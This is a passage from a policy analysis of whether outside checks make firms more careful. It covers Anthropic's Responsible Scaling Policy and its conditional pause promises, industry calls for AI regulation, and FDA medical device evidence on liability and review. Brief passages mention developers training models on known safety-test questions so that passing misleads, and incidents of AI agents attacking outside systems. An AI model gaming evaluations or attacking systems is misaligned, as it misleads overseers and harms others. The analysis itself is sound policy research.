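The hardest objection to this view is that a firm will work out what the reviewers measure, do enough to pass, and stop. Carpenter and Ting's model can't settle whether firms do this, because its firms can't adjust quality to match the bar. The average quality of approved products in the model often equals the regulator's minimum exactly, but that is because weak products get approved along with promising ones. The model does show how much a regulator can miss. In the example with a bar of 41, weak products could make up almost half of the applications that arrive after one pass before the regulator would do better to refuse them all.

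Supporters can reply that a firm doing just enough to pass still does more than it would have without the approval requirement, provided the required standard is higher than its own. Lawsuits can push the firm to do more if approval doesn't block them. The reply also depends on the kind of test. Carpenter and colleagues assume that experiments are unbiased and that nobody can anticipate their results. A good clinical trial comes close to this, since the most dependable way to pass is to have a drug that works. An AI developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model on them, and a pass is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

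### Whether checks replace or reinforce a firm's own effort

Both sides agree that firms will do what they must to pass a check, but they disagree about whether stricter checks lead firms to do more or less safety work beyond what is required. On one view, outside checks replace a firm's own effort, so it does less of this work. On the other, they reinforce that effort, so the firm does more, perhaps because it expects courts to demand more of it or because inspectors make it take its own promises seriously.

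Both formal models can be right because they describe different situations. The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model can leave work to the downstream firm unless suitable rules bind both, while the firm in Kolstad and colleagues' model has nobody to pass the work to. A developer's response to a check may therefore depend on whether the checker will fix the product or send it back.

The tests a firm runs by choice would be a better sign of which effect is stronger than its total spending on safety, because a firm that must pass an outside check may spend more only because it has to. Suppose a regulator chose some developers at random, tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, and left everyone's exposure to lawsuits unchanged. The outside check would be replacing internal effort if the chosen developers then ran fewer optional tests for the same danger, and reinforcing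 it if they ran more. The number of dangerous models released would matter too, since a good enough outside test could protect the public even if developers did less. Factory inspections in the drug and device industries come closer to this experiment than premarket review does, because inspectors can visit one plant and not another while the law stays the same for both.

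## The view that developers, governments and society must share the task

Developers of frontier AI seldom claim that their own safeguards are enough. They argue that each company can remove part of the danger, and that other companies, governments and the rest of society must deal with what remains. Anthropic has set out this position in unusual detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework that took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

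Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which nobody can get the result everyone wants by acting alone. The danger to the public depends on all the world's powerful models, not only Anthropic's. If one developer stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, and that it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry on its own.

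### One danger and two standards

The policy has a table with a row for each of four dangerous abilities. One row covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a leading specialist, of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred. The other two columns then set different standards:

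| | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, and extend them to more uses | Make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably |
| Theft of the model | Keep security at least as strong as at present | Probably reach SL4, the second-highest security level defined by the research institute RAND |
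| Help for governments | Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on early detection and response | None listed in this row |

Anthropic's present protections, called ASL-3, include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company designed these protections mainly to guard against people with fairly modest resources and expertise. The threshold in this row concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic's minimum plan does not require it to stop such a team, though it might well do more than the plan requires.

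Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide standard for simpler weapons and for sabotage by AI systems. It states no such expectation for new weapons, where part of the remaining work would fall to the policymakers it advises. Governments can pay for laboratories that detect outbreaks early, but a company's advice does not oblige officials to act. The danger from new weapons could therefore fall into a responsibility gap even if everyone involved had read the table.

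### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. The two strongest apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company may therefore soon face the decisions these promises cover.

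| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
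| A rival is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's appendix, which makes no commitment for that case. But Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it made clear in an April revision that it might pause. It also promises a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but it would not necessarily delay a model to adopt one.

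The appendix doesn't cover the case that the collective-action argument is about, and a single careless rival is enough to produce that case. Suppose three equally advanced developers all adopt the appendix. If all three have strong safeguards, any developer whose safeguards fall behind has to delay until it catches up. If none of them has strong safeguards, none has to act first. Such promises can keep a good situation from getting worse, but they can't create one. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

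### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this approach in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

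In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the old policy would persuade others to act. The company had planned to add safeguards when a model crossed a dangerous threshold and to show the evidence to governments and competitors. The plan partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks.

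It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company added safeguards anyway, but it had no clear proof of danger to show others. Meanwhile, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

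One company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that meeting RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

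Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. The objection about broken promises is hard to answer. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the promised pause, or a legislator who thought a law less urgent because of it, was relying on a safeguard that the company could withdraw on its own. Anthropic's difficulties explain why it changed the policy, but those people still lost a safeguard they had counted on.

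If Anthropic's account of its reasons is right, however, the change is not a case of the reliance effect. The company weakened its promise because it doubted that others would act, not because it trusted them to, and it thought its own restraint would therefore achieve little. Strong regulation should lead a firm that relies on others to do less, but it should lead a firm that fears careless rivals to promise more if the rules bind those rivals too. Similarly, the two firms in Laufer and colleagues' model invest more when each knows that the other must.

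### Whether stopping alone would help

Some outsiders defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives the example of a company that thinks advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if any of its rivals does. By that company's estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

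The bet depends on how staying in the race affects the company's rivals. If the company has a one-in-three chance of winning, then on these figures carrying on gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, against 60% if it stops. But if its presence makes its rivals hurry and lowers their chance of success from 60% to 50%, the two options are equal, and with any larger drop stopping would be better. Nobody has measured this effect, and all the percentages are guesses.

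Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the effect exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Being ahead gives Anthropic more of this influence, but he acknowledges that it also speeds up the field.

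Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He believes that even the best safety practice is still far from adequate, and if so, the second race doesn't make up for the first. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company can get others to improve their safety practices without being in the lead. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how good the best safety practice is. A reader who thinks that Anthropic's methods would make advanced AI safe has much more reason to want it in the lead.

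Any argument based on what rivals would do anyway also faces Thompson's objection that the excuse "someone else would have" clears everyone. Suppose five models can each help an attacker equally well and the attacker needs only one. Removing any single model would not reduce the danger, so each of the five developers can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to it. If that excuses them, no one is responsible for a danger that they could remove together.

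Anthropic calls this kind of comparison marginal risk analysis, and its policy sets conditions on using it. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of such an analysis, it must explain in its risk report how the analysis affected the decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These conditions make the excuse visible and harder to use casually, but five developers could still each use it with their own boards' approval.

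### What developers ask of governments

If one company can't solve the problem, the natural next step is to ask for rules that bind them all. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used aviation as its model for testing. OpenAI also called for mandatory rules in September.

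The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's June essay has one part on developers and another on society. According to The Decoder, developers' duties under the first part would include producing a risk report at least every six months and reporting serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. Each developer would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the company. To keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning them. The framework would also let the government block risky models.

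Such a law would pass the three tests fairly well for the dangers it covers. The developer would have to test and report, and the agency would receive the information and could stop the model. Amodei also wants companies that comply with AI legislation to remain liable for harm, so he is not asking for the kind of approval that produces the legal-protection effect. A developer may still have commercial reasons to want rules that its competitors must follow, but that does not make the rules worse for the public.

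Other statements name a task without assigning it to anyone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that "industry, government, and society at large" might need a way to buy time. They noted that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, and somebody would still have to decide when to use those tools.

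In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which it could carry out alone. The second requires the cooperation of other companies and, for legal reasons, government support, and the third requires China's cooperation.

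Two months later Amodei outlined a law that would make more of the request mandatory. Under it, the government could block the training of a frontier model or its use inside the company, as well as its commercial release. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power. But Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that a slowdown within the United States would be long enough. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They favour a pause as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate.

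In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents, naming one safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible. This is only a modest parallel for governments, but a statement that society must prepare likewise makes everyone responsible, whereas a law can name one agency. Until a legislature passes such a law, even a detailed proposal assigns the job to no one.

### The case for resilience

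Even a strict law on developers would miss some dangers, because models leak, attackers find ways round safeguards and developers in other countries may not follow the rules. This is the best reason to make society harder to harm. OpenAI made this argument in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), where it expected society to co-evolve with AI and called for a "resilience ecosystem" like the one that grew up around the internet. Encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams together reduced the internet's risks to a level that people could live with, rather than any single company or policy doing so.

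The argument for sharing the task does not depend on trusting developers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made an independent case for it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge reform of institutions. They think preparing society is valuable in itself, and not merely as a way to limit the harm careless companies cause. A hospital that keeps working during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker used a frontier model, an older one or no AI at all.

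Cybersecurity is a more hopeful comparison for some dangers than for others. A bank that fixes its software protects its own money, so it has a reason to pay for the work even if nobody assigns it. Early detection of a new disease mostly protects people outside the hospital or city that pays for it, so each hospital or city may wait for another to pay. In the second part of its June framework, Anthropic asks for investments across governments and industries to make biological and cyber attacks harder. Private interest is unlikely to produce enough investment against biological attacks in particular, so someone needs a budget for that work and an instruction to spend it.

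Resilience also takes time to build. A bank can install a software fix within days if it hears about the weakness, but a country can't build a network of disease laboratories in the time between one developer discovering a dangerous ability and a competitor releasing it. A developer that counts on society to absorb a danger therefore has to check whether the defence exists yet. Releasing the model because a defence is expected later is a clear example of the reliance effect.

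### What developers do without being told

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the largest developers still make some sacrifices that no law requires, though talk of shared responsibility could be a cover for doing less. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not meet the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

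Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

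Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the training delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland and colleagues estimate a median of two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The company's research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait, and by 126 days with the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose at first. These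 delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September slowing down might provide. They are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

But days of delay are a poor measure of what the six weeks could achieve. If Anthropic uses them to make its models much harder to steal, the public may gain a good deal even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time, and the forecasters did not estimate that benefit. The cost to the company is also uncertain. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which hardly suggests that investors expected a large loss, but one day's trading less than two weeks after a stock market debut is weak evidence.

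The documents and decisions show that Anthropic makes fewer unconditional promises than it did in 2023 but still does more than the law requires. It says that others must act, but so far it has also acted itself. OpenAI's decision fits the same description. Neither case shows what the companies would have done under a stronger regulator, and both decisions were partly prompted by growing pressure on the industry after several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

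Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay really slows a developer down. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would spend the six weeks refining the result, as it might have done anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company could in principle find out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A government that wants to use the extra time to prepare hospitals or write rules needs to know beforehand how long it will have, and at present the developer can change its plans.

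## Whether device makers take less care when approval protects them in court

Medical devices offer better evidence than AI on how firms respond to outside checks, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not for similar ones. Some of these changes removed a review and also exposed makers to lawsuits, while others only removed the review. Comparing the results helps to separate the effect of legal protection from the effect of relying on the regulator to catch problems.

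### What a legal shield does to the sums

Suppose a device could cause $1 billion of harm, and $5 million of extra care would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the public gains twice what the care costs. The maker's own gain depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for:

| Maker's position | Expected payment without the care | Expected payment with it | Saving | Worth $5 million? |
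|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Has a full compliance defence | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Has no defence but owns only $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | No |

The firm in the last row is partly judgment-proof, in Shavell's sense. In this example, the threat of lawsuits makes the care worth its cost only for a firm that owns more than $500 million. Removing a compliance defence should therefore make rich firms more careful and have much less effect on poorer ones.

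These calculations leave out what the regulator requires. If the FDA already requires the $5 million of care, removing both that requirement and the legal defence changes nothing at a rich firm, while the poorer firm stops paying for the care. Removing a review along with its legal protection can make a firm more careful only if the review required too little. Rogers proves a version of this in a mathematical model, and he thinks 510(k) review may require too little.

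### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers studied two kinds of change in FDA device classification. In the first, the FDA chose on its own initiative to move 12 device types from class III to class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and spinal fusion devices. Their makers then faced 510(k) review instead of full premarket approval. In the second, in 1996 and 1998, the agency moved many simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, which freed new versions from premarket review.

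Leaving class II also meant losing a legal defence. Rogers cites a law article which found that before 1996 "virtually every court" treated FDA review of class II and class III devices as a defence against injury claims. Makers of class I devices had no such defence because the FDA had not approved their devices.

The FDA's database of injuries was growing and reports were rising for many devices, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences. He took the change in reports for devices whose rules the FDA had relaxed, and subtracted the change for similar devices whose class had stayed the same. Suppose that reports on hospital beds rise from 0.1 to 1 a year, while those on comparable products rise from 0.1 to 3. Beds then have two fewer reports a year than if they had followed the other products, which is about two-thirds lower.

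The result depends on choosing good comparisons, so Rogers tried three sets:

- **Matched devices:** the two types with the most similar records over the previous five years, among those the FDA never reclassified.
- **Devices for similar conditions:** for example, contact lenses for extended wear, which stayed in class III when lenses for daily wear moved to class II.
- **Devices that moved later:** types that the FDA eventually reclassified in the same way, but only after the period he studied.

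The method is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change in rules, and Rogers found no sign that their trends differed beforehand. Firms would also have had difficulty predicting the changes. In 1996 the FDA chose devices using an internal score based partly on past deaths and injuries, and it did not disclose the cutoff in advance.

The estimates against matched devices were:

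| Yearly reports per device type | Class II to I: average before | Class II to I: estimated change | Class III to II: average before | Class III to II: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | 0.25 | +2.97 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | 0.07 | +0.67 |
| Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0.08 | +0.89 |

Only the two changes in hospitalisations are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated drop of 1.77 hospitalisations a year per device type can exceed the starting rate of 0.14 because it is measured relative to the comparison devices. Reports on those devices rose by well over one a year, while reports on the exempted devices did not rise as much.

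After devices moved from class II to class I, hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. He estimates that deaths fell by 40–70%, but calls this result only suggestive. Each device type had only about one death every five years, so a few cases could change the estimate considerably.

Inventors also seemed to pay more attention to safety. Before the change, a device type had about a 5% chance of having at least one new patent stressing safety in a given year, and that chance roughly doubled afterward. One such patent added an alarm to medical gas gauges to warn of dangerous pressure. A patent that mentions safety may not lead to a safer product, but it is a sign of what a firm's engineers were working on, and it does not depend on anyone reporting an injury.

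The move from class III to class II brought no such improvement. Rogers describes the safety results as inconsistent and points to a possible rise in hospitalisations. The evidence for a rise is stronger in his robustness checks, where an alternative statistical method finds a significant increase against all three sets of comparison devices. But firms also submitted about four times as many new devices of these types as before, relative to the comparison group. If doctors used more of them, injuries could have risen even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers couldn't adjust for use because he could link too few of these devices to insurance records.

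He nevertheless estimates that such moves are worthwhile on balance. His rough calculation weighs 1.08 extra deaths a year for each device type, valued at $10 million per death, against $32 million of new patented inventions. The estimate for deaths is very uncertain, ranging from a small fall to more than two extra a year. The estimated benefit depends on his assumption that a fifth of a patent's market value is a gain to society and the rest comes at competitors' expense.

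### Why Rogers credits lawsuits

Ending review exposed makers to lawsuits, but it also let in new competitors. Competition or new ideas might have made the devices safer even without lawsuits. Rogers has two reasons for thinking that lawsuits mattered most.

Larger firms improved more. Among the largest third of the publicly traded firms in the data, the chance of a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. Smaller firms responded less, and serious injuries from their devices fell by less. This fits the calculation above, because a rich firm has more to lose in court. But large firms differ from small ones in other ways too, and may have had more engineers working on safety. The data on assets also leave out private companies, so they provide little evidence about the very small firms that are most likely to be judgment-proof. For firms with few assets, Rogers suggests compulsory liability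 insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge more for risky products and set conditions on their use.

The other reason comes from 2015, when the FDA exempted more than 200 further class II device types from 510(k) review. By then the courts had changed their approach, and most of these devices had no legal protection to lose. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, life-threatening events or deaths, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. Yet the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, a much stronger response than in the 1990s. If new competitors had caused the earlier gains in safety, safety should have improved after the 2015 exemptions as well.

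| Change | FDA review before sale | Protection from lawsuits | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | Lighter | Mostly kept | No consistent change, possible rise |
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Ended | Lost | Fell |
| Class II to I, 2015 | Ended | Mostly none to lose | No detectable change |

This pattern supports the legal-protection effect, since injuries fell only when makers lost legal protection. It gives little support to the reliance effect. If makers had been counting on the FDA's reviewers to catch their mistakes, they should have become more careful whenever a review ended or became lighter, whether or not their legal protection changed. There is no sign that they did so in 2015 or when devices moved from class III to class II.

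The reliance effect could still have been at work in 2015 without showing up in the number of injuries. Ending a review lets through the dangers reviewers would have caught, but it may also lead firms to check more themselves. If reviewers had been stopping a tenth of the dangerous designs, and firms began to stop about as many more on their own, injuries would have stayed the same. A review based on similarity to older devices may also have given makers of such simple products little to rely on. A firm might rely much more on a reviewer who tests its product thoroughly.

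### How far to trust the injury reports

The FDA's injury database was still adding sources when the agency made the first exemptions. It began to cover reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, points out that many of the moves from class II to class I happened in the same period. If the new sources added more reports on the comparison devices than on the exempted ones, the exempted devices would seem to have become safer even if they hadn't changed.

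Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, also doubted that similar trends before the exemptions were as reassuring as they looked. When a database records almost no injuries for either group, their injury trends will look similar whether or not the devices are alike. He suggested finding older reports from outside the database, or using only the kinds of report it had covered throughout.

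The December 2025 version of the study partly answers this. Rogers accepts that the manufacturers' reports probably inflated the early fall in injuries, but serious injuries still fell when he counted only reports from other sources. The manufacturers' reports alone showed a similar pattern, with more uncertainty in the later years. For 15 exempted device types, he could also calculate injuries per medical procedure, and the improvement was at least as strong.

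Recalls, which firms can't easily hide, also suggest that safety improved. From about seven years after the exemptions, the exempted devices had roughly half as many recalls a year as the comparison devices. Redesigned products may well take that long to reach hospitals, but over seven years other things could also have caused the difference. The recall data begin only in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar records before the exemptions. Together, these checks make it fairly likely that safety improved, but the figure of 61–71% could easily be too high.

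In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection of class II devices in general, in the same year that the FDA made its first exemptions. Devices exempted in 1998 had therefore already lost some of their protection, as had the class II devices that the FDA kept under review. Where Rogers compares exempted devices with others that stayed in class II, the difference in exposure to lawsuits may have been modest, which makes lawsuits a less convincing explanation for a large difference in injuries. Some of his comparison devices had always been in class I, however, and had no such protection to lose. If exempted devices improved relative to those, the cause could be the court's ruling or the FDA's exemption, but either would have exposed makers to more lawsuits.

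Fiedler also asked why the FDA had treated the "matched" devices differently if they were so similar. The agency picked devices with good safety records, and for the 1998 exemptions it required no reported deaths in previous years. Rogers accepts that his results apply to the safer devices within each class. None of the devices he studied sustains life, so the results do not show that the FDA could stop reviewing heart valves and leave safety to the courts.

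### Why younger devices fared worse

Lawsuits can make a firm guard against dangers it knows about or could discover. They are less useful when nobody yet knows how a product is likely to fail, which is also when testing before sale reveals the most. Rogers therefore checked whether the results depended on how long a type of device had existed. For each type, he estimated how relaxing the rules had changed the share of injury reports that were serious, and compared this with the number of years since the first study, patent or FDA submission.

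After a device type moved from class III to class II, safety on average worsened if the type was less than about 30 years old and improved if it was older. For moves from class II to class I, the break-even age was about 63 years. More than 80% of today's class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of class II types are over 63, so Rogers sees many candidates for lighter review.

The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, including some that the FDA moved at manufacturers' request. The 63-year figure comes from 293 types but is less reliable. Each extra year of age was associated with a change of only about 0.03 percentage points in the share of serious reports, and the relationship was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Because the share changes so little with age, a small error in estimating it can move the break-even age by decades. Rogers also relied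 partly on an AI model to date the devices, and its dates matched his own only fairly well in a test on 25 types.

The general pattern is more believable than either number. It is also a reason for caution about frontier AI, because companies have been selling general-purpose AI models for only a few years and are still finding new ways the models fail. Exposing developers to lawsuits might make them more careful about known dangers, but the device evidence does not support dropping tests of an unfamiliar technology and relying on the courts.

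### What changed after *Riegel*

Unlike the FDA's exemptions in the 1990s, the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* changed device makers' legal protection without changing how the FDA reviewed their devices. The 1976 device law was ambiguous, so until *Riegel* it was unclear how far FDA approval blocked lawsuits under state law. The court decided that approval blocked claims about whatever the FDA had reviewed, which usually includes the design. Makers of 510(k) devices did not gain the same protection, so they can serve as a comparison group.

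The case for protecting makers of approved devices in court is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, using experts and a large body of evidence. A jury sees one injured person and may condemn a design that saves far more people than it hurts. The case against this protection is that the maker loses a reason to improve a design the FDA has already approved.

The ruling reduced lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. After 2008, major litigation over fully approved devices became less common relative to litigation over the 510(k) devices with the most injury reports. Some litigation continued because the court's language suggested that patients might still sue if a particular device had been badly made, and their lawyers tried to bring cases on that basis.

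Firms appear to have responded to the new protection. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling relative to those in low-risk categories. They conclude that firms are sensitive to the risk of being sued. That supports an assumption behind the legal-protection effect, but it is not evidence that firms took less care in making their products. A device for a dangerous heart condition can be high-risk and still well made, and some patients may have gained treatments that firms would otherwise have kept off the market for fear of lawsuits.

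Doctors also changed how they treated patients, in ways that Gentry and McMichael consider consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. A patient who can't sue the manufacturer over a bad design may sue the doctor who chose the device. This gives doctors more reason to choose carefully and manufacturers less reason to fix the design, even though doctors can't redesign an implant and usually know less than the manufacturer about how it might fail.

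### Whether lawsuits lead to safer devices

Galasso and Luo also looked at what firms did after patients sued them. Devices that the firms introduced during litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths than those introduced before it, and devices introduced afterward had fewer still. Serious harm also made up a smaller share of all reports. Firms became more likely to file safety patents during litigation, but this likelihood returned to its earlier level once the cases ended.

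This fits Rogers's explanation, but it has a similar weakness. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients received each device, so reports could have fallen because doctors used the new devices less or avoided giving them to the sickest patients. The patent data don't have this problem, and they suggest that at least some of the improvement came from a change in what firms were working on.

Lawsuits also had a drawback for safety. While a case was active, firms became about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the same product category. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, and submissions recovered about two years after it ended. One likely reason is that lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a case, because a redesign can look like an admission that the original was defective. Some patients may have kept receiving an older, more dangerous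 device because its maker was afraid to replace it.

Lawsuits also depend on information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices file some injury and malfunction reports in bulk, in a database the public could not see. By the end, the arrangement covered 102 product categories and 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely, while additional reports in the hidden database made no difference. A maker whose problems appeared only in the hidden database could be safer from lawsuits than a competitor whose similar problems were public, even without protection from the courts.

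Light review and strong legal protection are more worrying together than either is alone. Devices in the FDA's breakthrough programme can reach the market with more uncertainty about their risks, and those that receive full approval can still qualify for protection under *Riegel*. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, writes that some of these devices have already harmed patients, who are likely to have limited remedies in court. He proposes loosening the protection for breakthrough devices and having the FDA supervise them more closely both during and after the programme. How far courts would need to loosen it depends on how much the missing safeguards cost. In the $5 million example, a rich maker would have reason to pay for the safeguard only if it expected to be held liable for more than half of the harm.

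## Whether inspections and reporting duties make drug and device firms more careful

After approval, the FDA continues to oversee a manufacturer for as long as its product is on sale. It inspects the manufacturer's factories and requires the firm to report injuries and finish any outstanding required studies. Passing an inspection does not protect a firm from lawsuits as full device approval can, so inspections help show how outside checks affect firms' care when those checks bring no legal protection.

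If a factory counts on inspectors to find its mistakes, its own checks should improve when the inspectors stop visiting. If it is careful because it fears being caught, or because visits remind its staff of the rules, its checks should get worse.

### What inspectors find

FDA inspectors mostly examine how a factory works rather than the products it makes. For example, they check whether staff follow written procedures and investigate problems. Inspectors list any breaches on a Form 483, and managers have 15 days to explain how they will correct them. The FDA then grades the inspection as calling for no action, voluntary action or official action. Official action most often means a recall, but it can go as far as prosecution.

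Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, analysed 14,162 inspections that 783 FDA investigators made at 3,753 drug factories between 1990 and 2003. The law required a visit at least every two years. Visits were about 500 days apart on average, but the longest gap was more than 13 years.

The result of an inspection depended heavily on the investigator. After allowing for differences between factories and products, Macher and colleagues found that the strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to call for official action. An investigator who had made ten inspections in the past year was also 20 percentage points more likely to do so than one who had made five, but inspections from the year before that generally made no clear difference.

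A factory's record therefore depends on both how well the factory is run and how closely the inspector looks. Suppose a factory has a serious fault at 30% of visits. An inspector who spots two-thirds of such faults will report one at 20% of visits, and an inspector who spots a third of them will report one at 10%. If the second inspector replaced the first, the factory would seem to have halved its faults even though it had not changed.

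Macher and colleagues also found that serious violations were more common when more time had passed since the last inspection, as one would expect if factories became less careful between inspections. But the link lost statistical significance once they accounted for lasting differences between the factories that the FDA inspected most often. The link may have arisen because badly run factories waited longer for an inspection.

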